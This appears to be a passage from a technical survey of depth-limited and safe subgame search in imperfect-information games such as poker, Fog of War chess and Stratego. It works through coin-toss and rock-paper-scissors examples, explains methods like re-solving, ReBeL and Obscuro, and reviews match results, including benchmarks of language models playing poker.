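The learners in the last section try to prepare a strategy for every decision before play begins. Chess programs leave most of that work until play, when they search the moves that can follow from the current position and ignore the rest of the game. The same approach would be useful in poker, because two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. But when players have hidden information, the right play in one part of a game can depend on what the opponent could have earned in another part, even one that play never reached. A program that searches only the current part therefore needs a summary of the rest, which counterfactual values can provide.

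### The coin toss

*Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a small game. A coin lands Heads or Tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. He can sell the coin, which earns him $0.50 if it landed Heads and costs him $0.50 if it landed Tails. Or he can play, and player 2 then either guesses the side or forfeits. He loses $1 if she guesses right and wins $1 if she guesses wrong or forfeits.

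If player 2 always guesses Heads, player 1 sells when the coin lands Heads and plays when it lands Tails, which earns him $0.75 on average. If she always guesses Tails, he plays on Heads and sells on Tails, for an average of $0.25. Her best strategy is to guess Heads a quarter of the time and Tails otherwise. Playing then earns him the same as selling, whichever side lands, and his average is $0.

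If the sale prices are swapped, so that Tails is the lucky side, player 2's best strategy becomes guessing Heads three quarters of the time, even though the part of the game where she guesses hasn't changed. She therefore can't work out her best strategy from that part alone.

Since each side comes up half the time, the counterfactual value of selling is 1/4 with Heads and −1/4 with Tails. If player 2 guesses Heads with probability p and Tails with probability q, the counterfactual value of playing is (1 − 2p)/2 with Heads and (1 − 2q)/2 with Tails. Player 1's best average payoff is the larger of the two values for Heads plus the larger of the two for Tails.

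### Why beliefs are not enough

Suppose player 2 already has a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint. In the blueprint that Brown and Sandholm use, player 1 plays three quarters of the time with Heads and half the time with Tails. Player 2 then guesses Heads half the time, guesses Tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. If player 1 best-responds to her strategy, he earns $0.50 per game.

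If she searches for a better strategy in the obvious way, by assuming that he followed the blueprint, her strategy becomes more exploitable. By Bayes' rule she believes that the coin shows Heads with probability 3/5, so she always guesses Heads. A player 1 who expects this sells every Heads and plays every Tails, which raises his earnings to $0.75. Researchers therefore call this method unsafe.

Even a perfect blueprint doesn't prevent the problem. In *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*, Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) consider rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first and hides his choice. If player 2 assumes he chose each option a third of the time, all her replies earn zero on average, so a solver may choose rock for her every time. In equilibrium, player 1's counterfactual values are 0 for all three choices. Against constant rock, they are 0 for rock,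 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. The increase for paper is what he could gain by changing his earlier move, which her belief about his past play doesn't account for.

### Re-solving with a guaranteed alternative

Burch and colleagues use these values to make the search safe. They define a subgame as a set of histories that contains, for each history in it, every history that can follow and every history that either player could confuse with it. In poker, a subgame usually covers all the hands that are possible after a particular sequence of bets and shared cards. At the start of the subgame, the program groups the histories into information sets for player 1 according to what he has seen and done, even if player 2 moves next. For each set, it saves the counterfactual value that player 1's best response earns against player 2's old strategy.

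To find a new strategy for player 2, the program solves a modified game:

1. Chance picks a starting history h with probability proportional to π₋₁(h), which leaves out player 1's own earlier moves.
2. Player 1 learns which of his information sets he is in, and either takes the saved value or enters the subgame.
3. If he enters, play continues under the original rules.

In an equilibrium of this game, player 1 earns the sum of the saved values. He can get that much by never entering, and player 2 can prevent him from getting more by using her old strategy. If her new strategy let him earn more than the saved value at some set, he could enter there, take the saved values everywhere else, and earn more than the sum. So his best-response value is no higher than before at any set on the cut.

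The rest of the proof uses the same backward induction used earlier to find best responses. Player 2's strategy outside the subgame hasn't changed, so what player 1 can earn from endings there hasn't changed either. None of the values at the cut has risen, so no earlier value can rise, including the one at the start of the game. The new strategy is therefore no more exploitable than the old one.

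In the coin toss, the saved values are 0 for Heads and 1/4 for Tails. Player 2 may use any strategy with p ≥ 1/2 and q ≥ 1/4, including the blueprint with its pointless forfeits. Her optimal strategy, with p = 1/4, is not allowed because it raises the value of playing Heads from 0 to 1/4. The increase would do no harm, since player 1 could sell Heads for 1/4 anyway, but the modified game contains no information about selling.

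### Max-margin and gifts

The max-margin variant looks for the strategy that maximizes the smallest reduction in player 1's values across the information sets. To do this, the program subtracts the saved values from the payoffs and lets player 1 choose which information set to start from. In the coin toss, the reductions are p − 1/2 for Heads and q − 1/4 for Tails. If player 2 never forfeits, the two reductions are equal at p = 5/8.

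| Player 2's strategy | Guess Heads, guess Tails, forfeit | Value of playing Heads | Value of playing Tails | Player 1's best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Unsafe search | 1, 0, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Max-margin | 5/8, 3/8, 0 | −1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Best strategy that re-solving allows | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Optimal | 1/4, 3/4, 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |

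Max-margin improves on the blueprint, but it optimizes for lowering the value of playing Heads, even though player 1 would rather sell Heads. Re-solving allows a better strategy, but a solver may just as easily return the blueprint.

Brown and Sandholm's method, reach subgame solving, adds information from outside the subgame. When player 1 plays Heads against the blueprint, he gives up the 1/4 that selling would have earned. This loss counts as a gift, and the method raises the limit for Heads by up to 1/4, which allows the optimal strategy. However, a program that searches whichever subgame comes up has to divide the gift among the subgames. Otherwise player 1 could collect all of it in each one, and playing Heads would become better than selling.

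A very bad blueprint can prevent a safe search from improving on it. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) gives an example in rock-paper-scissors where the blueprint always plays rock. The opponent's value for scissors is then −1, and the only strategy that keeps it there is to always play rock. Both re-solving and max-margin therefore return the blueprint, which always loses to paper.

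### Solving a game in pieces

Burch and colleagues also used the idea to solve games that don't fit in memory. Their algorithm, CFR-D, divides a game into a trunk, which contains the early decisions, and the subgames that follow it. In each round it does the following for one subgame at a time:

1. Solve the subgame, given the current strategies in the trunk.
2. Use the counterfactual values at its start to update the regrets in the trunk.
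3. Add those values to a running average and discard the subgame's strategy.

When play later reaches a subgame, the program re-solves it from the averages. If a game with S histories splits evenly halfway down, the trunk and each subgame have roughly √S histories, so the program needs memory for about √S histories instead of S.

The saved values are only approximate, and Burch and colleagues bound the effect. Re-solving one subgame for both players raises exploitability by at most

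(N − 1) × ε_S + ε_R,

where N is the number of information sets at the start of the subgame, counting both players, ε_S is the exploitability of the original subgame strategy in the full game, and ε_R is the exploitability of the new strategy in the modified game. After the first three shared cards in hold'em, each player may hold any of 1,176 hands, so N is 2,352. An error of a thousandth of a chip in the original strategy could then cost more than two chips in the worst case.

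### Choosing among equally good solutions

Re-solving usually allows many strategies, as it did in the coin toss. They are equally good in the modified game, because player 1 can always take the saved values. They can differ greatly in the full game, because opponents who never enter the subgame in the modified game may often reach it in real play. The modified game gives player 2 no reason to play well against these opponents, beyond keeping their values below the limits. This is an example of the lack of sequential rationality discussed earlier.

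Kubíček and colleagues correct it by requiring player 1 to make each of his choices in the modified game with at least a tiny probability proportional to a prior. They suggest basing the prior on how often the blueprint brings him to each information set. They prove that for any equilibrium of the modified game, there is a refined equilibrium that is at least as good for player 2 at every set on the cut.

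A poor prior can still leave player 2 no better off against a best response. In the coin toss, the blueprint prior gives more weight to Heads, so player 2 guesses Heads three quarters of the time and Tails the rest. She no longer forfeits, and she earns more if player 1 follows the blueprint. But a best-responding player 1 sells whenever the coin lands Heads and plays whenever it lands Tails, and he still averages $0.50.

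Kubíček and colleagues measured the effect of the prior in five-card Goofspiel, Leduc poker and a version of liar's dice with one four-sided die per player. They used 25 blueprints from different stages of a CFR run and 20 random ones, and solved every subgame after a fixed point in the game with 5,000 iterations of CFR. The prior reduced exploitability by more than half in some cases and never increased it. Without a prior, max-margin often beat re-solving, as earlier work suggested. With the blueprint prior, re-solving beat max-margin in Leduc. It also performed about as well as unsafe search when the blueprint was poor, and it did not make good blueprints worse, as unsafe search can.

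Kubíček and colleagues then tested programs that search again at every decision and look only one move ahead. They used larger games, seven-card Goofspiel and liar's dice with two four-sided dice per player, so they compared each method by its win rate against whichever other method did best against it. In Goofspiel, unsafe search did well and max-margin did badly, with or without a prior. In liar's dice the ranking was reversed. Re-solving with the blueprint prior did well in both games.

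A win rate against a handful of similar programs is a weak substitute for exploitability, and two games are too few to tell which features of a game favour which method. But the reversal makes it unwise to choose a method from its results in one game, and the blueprint prior is the safer default for now.

### Why a position needs more than one value

So far, each search has continued to the end of the game. In a large game, the program has to stop earlier and estimate what happens next. Chess programs assign a single number to each position where the search stops, but this fails in games with hidden information.

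*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win involving scissors counts double. In equilibrium, each player plays rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and every choice is worth zero. Suppose player 1 moves first, hidden from player 2, and uses a program that searches one move ahead. All three positions it reaches are worth zero, so the search gives no reason to prefer the equilibrium to playing rock every time. But the positions are worth zero only if player 1 chooses them in the equilibrium proportions. If he always plays rock, player 2 will learn to play paper, and the position after rock will be worth −1.

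The estimate therefore has to depend on the probabilities with which the players reach the depth limit. Brown and colleagues explain this with a game in which each player holds one of 52 cards. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards. They announce how often they would fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who sees the cards picks each player's move using the probabilities announced for the card that player holds. This doesn't change the strategy of the game, as long as the players know each other's strategies, but neither player has private information anymore. The situation at any point consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Brown and colleagues call it a public belief state.

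DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, introduced a neural network that estimates values from this kind of input. In *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026), the formula for such a network amounts to

values at the cut = f(player 1's reach probabilities, player 2's reach probabilities, public information).

The output is also a vector, with one value for each information set of each player. In the game with 52 cards, it would contain 104 numbers. Each round of CFR changes both strategies and therefore the reach probabilities at the depth limit, so the program has to run the network again. Li and Huang weight the network's outputs by counterfactual reach before passing them up the tree.

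### Where the training examples come from

DeepStack's network learned from randomly generated situations, with random probabilities for the players' hands. A search had estimated the values of these situations. Brown and colleagues compare training on random situations like these to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. DeepStack made it work by using human-designed features and drawing on expert knowledge to choose the random situations.

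Brown and colleagues' program ReBeL trains its value network on situations that its own searches produce. It looks a few moves ahead from the current public belief state and runs CFR-D, using the network for the values at the depth limit. The average values at the start of the search become a training example. ReBeL then picks a CFR iteration at random and follows that iteration's strategies to the depth limit, with one player sometimes making random moves. It repeats the process from there until the game ends.

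Brown and colleagues tested this in a shortened version of no-limit hold'em in which neither player bets until the fourth shared card. The network trained by self-play reached the exploitability that CFR reaches on the full game after about 125 rounds. A network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. They also ran ReBeL on small versions of liar's dice, looking two moves ahead with 1,024 rounds per search:

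| Method | One die, five sides | One die, six sides | Two dice, three sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR on the full game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ReBeL with CFR-D | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Fictitious play on the full game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

ReBeL with CFR-D was around ten times as exploitable as CFR run on the full game, although the figures for ReBeL are upper bounds. ReBeL is meant for games where CFR can't be run on the full game, and it offers little in other games.

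ReBeL also has its own way to make search safe during play. It picks a round of CFR at random and assumes that everyone follows that round's strategies. In rock-paper-scissors with double scores, the chosen strategy may be to always show rock. This does no harm if ReBeL picks such a strategy only 40% of the time, since the opponent doesn't know which round it picked. ReBeL therefore doesn't need saved values or a modified game.

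*Student of Games* (2021) keeps the safe re-solving of Burch and colleagues. At each new decision, the program starts from its own reach probabilities and the opponent's counterfactual values, both saved from the previous search. Its algorithm, growing-tree CFR, alternates between improving the strategies in the current tree and adding new positions to the tree, so the search depth isn't fixed in advance. The same program can therefore play chess and Go as well as poker.

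### Letting players choose at the depth limit

Another approach does not use reach probabilities as inputs. At the depth limit, each player picks a strategy for the rest of the game from a short list, and the two choices determine the payoffs. Each position then has a small table of values instead of a single value. Brown, Sandholm and Amos introduced the idea in 2018 as multi-valued states.

Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which scores double whenever either player shows scissors. Suppose player 1's program stops after his move and lets player 2 choose from three strategies: always rock, always paper or always scissors. She can't see his move, so she must choose the same strategy at all three positions. The program then finds the equilibrium of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. If her list contains only rock and paper, the program plays paper 80% of the time and scissors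 20% of the time, and calculates an average win of 0.4 per game. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, it loses an average of 1.6 per game.

Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025), in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit*, consider these tables much easier to learn than a function of infinitely many possible reach probabilities. They also use the tables to exploit weak opponents. A program with a model of how an opponent plays later in the game can replace that opponent's list with the model. In their tests on poker and Battleship, this more than doubled the winnings against opponents whose mistakes came after the depth limit. A value network that assumes perfect play beyond that limit would not account for those mistakes.

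The drawback is that someone has to compute good strategies for the lists in advance. Brown and colleagues add that the time per search grows in proportion to the number of strategies. A value network avoids this computation but has to be accurate over a huge range of beliefs.

### How an error in the values affects the strategy

Suppose every learned value, expressed as the average payoff once play has reached the information set, is wrong by at most δ. Any plan that player 1 follows above the depth limit reaches the limit with a total probability of at most 1, so the error in the plan's estimated payoff is at most δ. Regret is the difference between two payoffs, so its error is at most 2δ. Even if CFR drives the measured regret to zero, each player's true regret and the exploitability may be as large as 2δ. Running more rounds doesn't reduce this error, and searching again at later decisions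 can add to it.

Brown and colleagues prove a bound for a complete game of repeated searches. With values within δ of the truth and T rounds of CFR per search, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium in which no player can gain more than

δ × C₁ + δ × C₂/√T,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. The δ in the second term looks like a mistake. It would mean that a program with perfect values plays an exact equilibrium after a single round of CFR, which isn't true in general. With C₂/√T instead, the first term is the cost of wrong values and the second is the cost of stopping the search early.

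They also prove that training can bring δ down to a constant divided by √T, but only for an idealised network that stores the latest value for every situation exactly. A real network is trained to make its typical error small, whereas δ is its largest error in any situation that could come up. The network may therefore look accurate in tests and still have a large δ because of a few rare situations.

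### Obscuro's compromises

Re-solving starts from all the histories that are consistent with public information. In two-player hold'em, there are at most about 1.6 million combinations of hidden cards. In Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares their pieces can move to, the number of consistent histories can reach 10¹⁸. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that searches this game without listing all of those histories.

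Obscuro keeps a list of the positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for each search. It also keeps positions from its last search tree if, given Obscuro's observations, the opponent might still consider them possible. It drops positions that matter only for longer chains of reasoning about what each player thinks the other knows. This makes the search feasible, but the proof of safety no longer applies.

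Obscuro searches a growing tree with predictive CFR+ and combines the two safe methods described above. When its current strategy keeps the opponent's values within the limits at every set, it uses max-margin to look for further improvement. Otherwise it uses re-solving, which is less pessimistic about which position the opponent is in.

For stability, Zhang and Sandholm also changed the saved values. Obscuro saves what the opponent earns when both players follow the strategies from the last search, instead of best-response values. Deep in the tree, the old strategy may be very rough, so a best response to it can earn far more than the opponent would against better play, which would make the limit too high.

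If the last search found an exact equilibrium of its tree, the current value equals the best-response value. Otherwise it can be lower, and then even the old strategy may fail to keep the opponent within the limits, so the proof fails there. Zhang and Sandholm's reasoning is plausible, but none of their tests isolates this change.

Zhang and Sandholm tested several other features by having Obscuro play a copy of itself without the feature. In re-solving, Obscuro gives more weight to sets that the opponent is likely to reach according to the last search, much as the blueprint prior does. It scored 53.3% over 10,000 games against a copy that weighted all sets equally. The quality of the values at the depth limit mattered much more. Obscuro takes these values from the chess engine Stockfish, which gives one number per position and assumes that both players can see the whole board. Against a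 copy that only counted material and visible squares, Obscuro scored 81.9% over 1,000 games. So single numbers can work well in practice, at least in a game this close to ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm suggest adding a choice of strategies at the depth limit to address the theoretical problem with single numbers.

### Completing more rounds in a few seconds

A program that searches during play may have only a few seconds per decision, so its strength depends partly on how many rounds of CFR it can finish. Li and Huang divide each pass through the tree into seven stages and run some of them at the same time, without changing the arithmetic. A GPU evaluates all the positions at the depth limit in one batch, while CPU cores compute the opponent's reach probabilities and the results of any showdowns.

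The tests used no-limit hold'em, with each search running to the end of the current betting round. The largest tree had two million information sets and just over a billion histories. Once there were shared cards on the table, each iteration took 47 to 54 milliseconds on five processor cores of a desktop machine, compared with 160 to 181 on one core. The program can complete about 100 iterations in five seconds, which is at the low end of the 100 to 1,000 that Brown and colleagues give as usual for top poker programs.

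Li and Huang also compared their program with PokerRL, an existing solver, on a small endgame in the last betting round. At equal running times, their program's exploitability was about seven times lower. Neither program used learned values, so the test shows the benefit of faster iterations but does not measure the network's error.

### Training during play instead of re-solving

All these programs build a search tree and store its strategies in a table, which is impossible when a subgame is too large. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a program that continues training a policy network during play. When it reaches a new decision, it samples situations it might be in, plays them out against itself and updates the network with a policy gradient method. It resets the network after each game so that changes made for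 one subgame don't damage play in others.

The program can imitate re-solving without building a modified game. A small temporary network learns whether the opponent should enter the subgame or take the saved value, which is an estimate of what the opponent earns when both players follow the blueprint. Another network generates the starting histories, weighted by the probabilities of chance events and the program's own moves, as in re-solving.

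There is another way to limit the damage. A penalty of strength η can keep the strategy close to the blueprint. If the blueprint has exploitability ε and no payoff is larger than M, Kubicek and colleagues prove that solving the whole game with this penalty gives a strategy with exploitability of at most

ε + M × √(4ε/η).

With ε = 0.01, η = 1 and M = 1, the bound is 0.21, so a good blueprint could still become much worse without violating it. When the program searches only part of the game, this guarantee doesn't cover the whole game.

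In small versions of Goofspiel, Leduc and Battleship, every method of training during play improved weak blueprints, and the method that imitates re-solving improved them most. With the strongest blueprints in Goofspiel and Leduc, that method slightly increased exploitability, even when given more time. Kubicek and colleagues suspect that the cause is noisy estimates and searches that stop before they converge. The proof of safety assumes exact values and an exact equilibrium, but this method only approximates both.

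In larger games, each method played head-to-head against the blueprint, which was given the same amount of extra time for ordinary training. Training on the current situation won more than 80% of games in Battleship. Searches that assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint often did better than the imitation of re-solving, although they are unsafe in theory. But the opponents in these matches were blueprints trained in the same way, so the assumption was close to the truth. An opponent who tried to exploit it would be a harder test.

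## Matches against people and other programs

Nobody can compute exact exploitability in no-limit hold'em, Fog of War chess or Stratego, so researchers mostly test programs for these games in matches. The result of a match depends on luck, on how good the opponents are and how hard they try, and on every part of the program at once.

### The first poker matches

Zinkevich and colleagues played their eight-class program against four entrants from the 2006 computer poker competition. It won an average of 385 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 336 for S2298, the earlier equilibrium program. Against each opponent, it won between 43 and 57 thousandths more per hand than S2298 did. Both averages are high mainly because some of the opponents were weak. One lost 746 thousandths per hand to the new program, about as much as a player who always folds would lose.

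In matches, the five-class version beat S2298 by 17 and the ten-class version beat it by 36. The programs played millions of hands and replayed the same cards with the seats swapped, so the margins are accurate to about 2. The win by 17 is the closest to a test of the algorithm, because the two programs used abstractions of similar size. But S2298 allowed fewer bets per round and grouped hands by a different measure. The ten-class version beat the five-class version by 20 with the same algorithm, so finer card classes helped at least as much as all the differences between the five-class version and S2298 combined.

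### DeepStack and the problem of luck

DeepStack saves the opponent's counterfactual values from one search to constrain the next, and its neural network estimates counterfactual values at the depth limit. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the program in late 2016. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the unit for all the no-limit margins below. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin.

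Even after so many hands, the 95% confidence interval around that figure was ±220. With that much noise, confirming an edge of 50 would take about 870,000 hands. In 2015 an earlier program, Claudico, lost to professionals by 91 over 80,000 hands, which were too few to rule out luck.

Moravčík and colleagues reduced the noise with a method called AIVAT. If DeepStack's estimated winnings average 3 chips over all the cards the dealer could turn over, and the actual card raises the estimate to 7, AIVAT subtracts the 4 extra chips as luck. It also corrects for DeepStack's own random choices. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, so they don't bias the result. The adjusted margin was 486 ± 40, and at this precision about 29,000 hands would confirm an edge of 50.

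The adjustment can greatly change an individual result. Martin Sturc, who finished first among the professionals, won 515 per hand in actual chips, but after the adjustment he had lost 70 ± 119, which is consistent with an even match.

The overall margin probably overstates DeepStack's advantage over a strong, determined opponent. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands requested, losing an average of 394 milli-big-blinds per hand. The published results imply that the other 22 lost about 740, roughly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Only the top three finishers received prizes, so a player who fell behind early had little reason to concentrate.

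### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm built, faced stronger opposition in January 2017. It beat four specialists in the two-player game by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. Libratus used a strategy computed in advance for an abstraction of the game, and re-solved subgames near the end of each hand. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that it made aggressive overbets (bets larger than the pot) that top players didn't use at the time. Its margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but the two programs played different opponents, so the margins don't show which was stronger.

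In 2019, Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus played six-player no-limit hold'em at tables with five professionals. After an adjustment for luck, it won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 25. If Pluribus had no edge, it would do at least this well about 3% of the time. With six players, low regret doesn't guarantee a Nash equilibrium, and even an exact equilibrium strategy can lose. The evidence that Pluribus plays well therefore comes from its match results, which makes the small sample a bigger concern than in the two-player game.

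### Why a winning program may still be exploitable

A player can have a serious weakness that never shows up in a match. In Kuhn poker, for example, player 2 loses nothing by never bluffing if player 1 plays an equilibrium strategy, so no number of hands against that strategy would reveal the weakness.

Moravčík and colleagues found the same thing in full-size poker. They used local best response, a method that uses a program's action probabilities to find the most profitable reply, assuming that nobody bets again. Its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. Two competition programs, Slumbot and Act1, were within 20 of each other head-to-head, but local best response won 4,020 per hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, more than either would have lost by folding every hand.

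Against DeepStack, local best response lost more than 350 per hand in every setting. This is good evidence that DeepStack lacks the crude weaknesses of the older programs, though a better search might still find other weaknesses. DeepStack's proof of low exploitability doesn't rule them out, because it doesn't account for the program considering only a few bet sizes to play at normal speed.

Slumbot also computed its strategy with CFR, so counterfactual values are not enough to make a program hard to exploit. DeepStack starts each search from the actual bets and cards, whereas Slumbot has to translate them into a simplified game.

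### Obscuro in Fog of War chess

Obscuro's search relies on saved counterfactual values and CFR. Zhang and Sandholm first tested it on players with ratings between 1450 and 2006. It won 97 of 100 games, after they excluded 17 for reasons such as disconnections and opponents who lost on purpose. It also scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program.

Obscuro then played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked player, whose rating was 2318. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4. Two equal players would produce a result at least this lopsided about 1.2% of the time. This makes Obscuro the likely favourite, but 20 games are too few to measure its advantage precisely. The 95% interval for its chance of winning a game runs from about 56% to 94%. Each player had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, which is normal for Fog of War chess, but the match doesn't show how a person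 would do with more time to think.

### Strong programs without counterfactual values

Stratego has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of hidden pieces, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em. The re-solving methods used in poker can't handle that many, so researchers have turned to learning from self-play. DeepMind's DeepNash learns with the method R-NaD and uses neither counterfactual values nor search. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place.

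Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that this test was too easy. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could use repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but DeepNash's later results support their criticism. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

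Their own program, Ataraxos, faced a harder test in 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew it wouldn't adapt to him, and he earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fixed fee. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. If the games were independent, a player equal to Niemeijer would do this well in fewer than three out of ten thousand such matches. The games weren't quite independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach between them, but that should have helped him. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

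A simpler learning method did well at Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained for seven days with an ordinary policy gradient method. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The first margin is far too large to be luck, but the second is less certain, since two equal players would finish at least that far apart about 6% of the time. The network also finished first in all ten weekly rankings while it played on the public ladder.

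These programs show that superhuman play in a large game with hidden information doesn't require counterfactual values. None of them played against DeepStack or Obscuro, so their results don't show which approach is better.

### Language models at the poker table

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests language models at poker against a standard opponent, the company's own program. That program combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning and beat Slumbot by 194 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 150,000 hands. Each language model played 5,000 hands without help, and the researchers adjusted the results with AIVAT. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while GPT-4 lost 1,362, about twice as much as a player who always folded. GPT-5.3 still misread its own cards in about 2% of hands.

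Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, gave language models written advice for each decision. Ordinary code classifies the cards and the betting, looks up the relevant rules and removes unreasonable actions, and the model picks from what is left. The table shows results against GTO Wizard's program, with the standard errors that Li and colleagues report:

| Player | Without the rules | With the rules |
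|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| Rules alone, no language model | | −132 ± 19 |

GPT-5.5 with the rules did better by 75 than either GPT-5.5 or the rules alone, which is more than two standard errors. The improvement for Opus 4.7 could be luck. The improvement for Opus 4.6 is hard to judge because Provost and colleagues give an error of 86 for the same unaided result, about twice the figure in the table.

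All three models still lost to GTO Wizard's program. Li and colleagues call their play expert-level, but the test included no human players. They also point out that the models lost less than Slumbot did against the same program. This is weak evidence that the models would beat Slumbot, since doing better against a common opponent doesn't guarantee a head-to-head win. Slumbot also played its match in 2022, and GTO Wizard's program may have changed since.

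The models don't use a solver during play, but the experts who wrote the rules had studied solvers' strategies, and the advice for the first betting round includes tables of how often to take each action with each hand. PokerSkill therefore shows that a language model can use knowledge that came partly from solvers, but it doesn't test how well a model plays without that knowledge.

Provost and colleagues acknowledge an important gap in their benchmark, which penalises actions that lose chips against equilibrium play but not playing the right actions at the wrong frequency, such as never bluffing in Kuhn poker. The language models they examined randomised too little, so these figures probably greatly understate how much an opponent who adapted to them could win.

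### Which part of a program wins the match

To find out what a component contributes, researchers can remove it and play the full program against the reduced one. Zhang and Sandholm did this with Obscuro at five seconds per move:

| Feature removed | Games | Full program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on randomising (at most three candidate moves) | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Revising plans for positions that Obscuro can rule out but its opponent can't | 1,000 | 58.0% |
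| Growing the tree with only one player exploring at a time | 10,000 | 53.3% |

Extra computing time also helped, but less and less. Doubling the time from a sixteenth to an eighth of a second per move gave a score of 56.4%, while doubling it from eight to sixteen seconds gave 52.3%. No feature in the table mattered as much as Stockfish's evaluations.

One comparison comes closer to testing CFR itself. A version of Obscuro that used CFR and a growing tree, with the other main search improvements switched off, scored 72.6% against the previous best program, which found its equilibria by linear programming. The result can't be credited to CFR alone, because the two programs also differed in how they chose which positions to add to the tree. The comparison also doesn't test counterfactual values against an alternative, because the dual variables of the linear program are counterfactual values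 too.

Sokota and colleagues measured how much Ataraxos benefits from search that doesn't use counterfactual values. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move and averages the predicted results. It then takes one more learning step to adjust its strategy for the current decision. In games between programs, search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218, enough to win about two games in three against the version without search. When the researchers removed the penalty that keeps the new strategy close to the trained one, the rating fell to 1733, well below that of the version without search.

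Matches with people are too short to measure such differences well. In Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer played 50 games against the network alone and 50 against the network with search. With draws counted as half a win, the program scored 55% in the first series and 67% in the second. That fits the ratings, but two series of 50 games could easily differ by 12 percentage points through luck alone.
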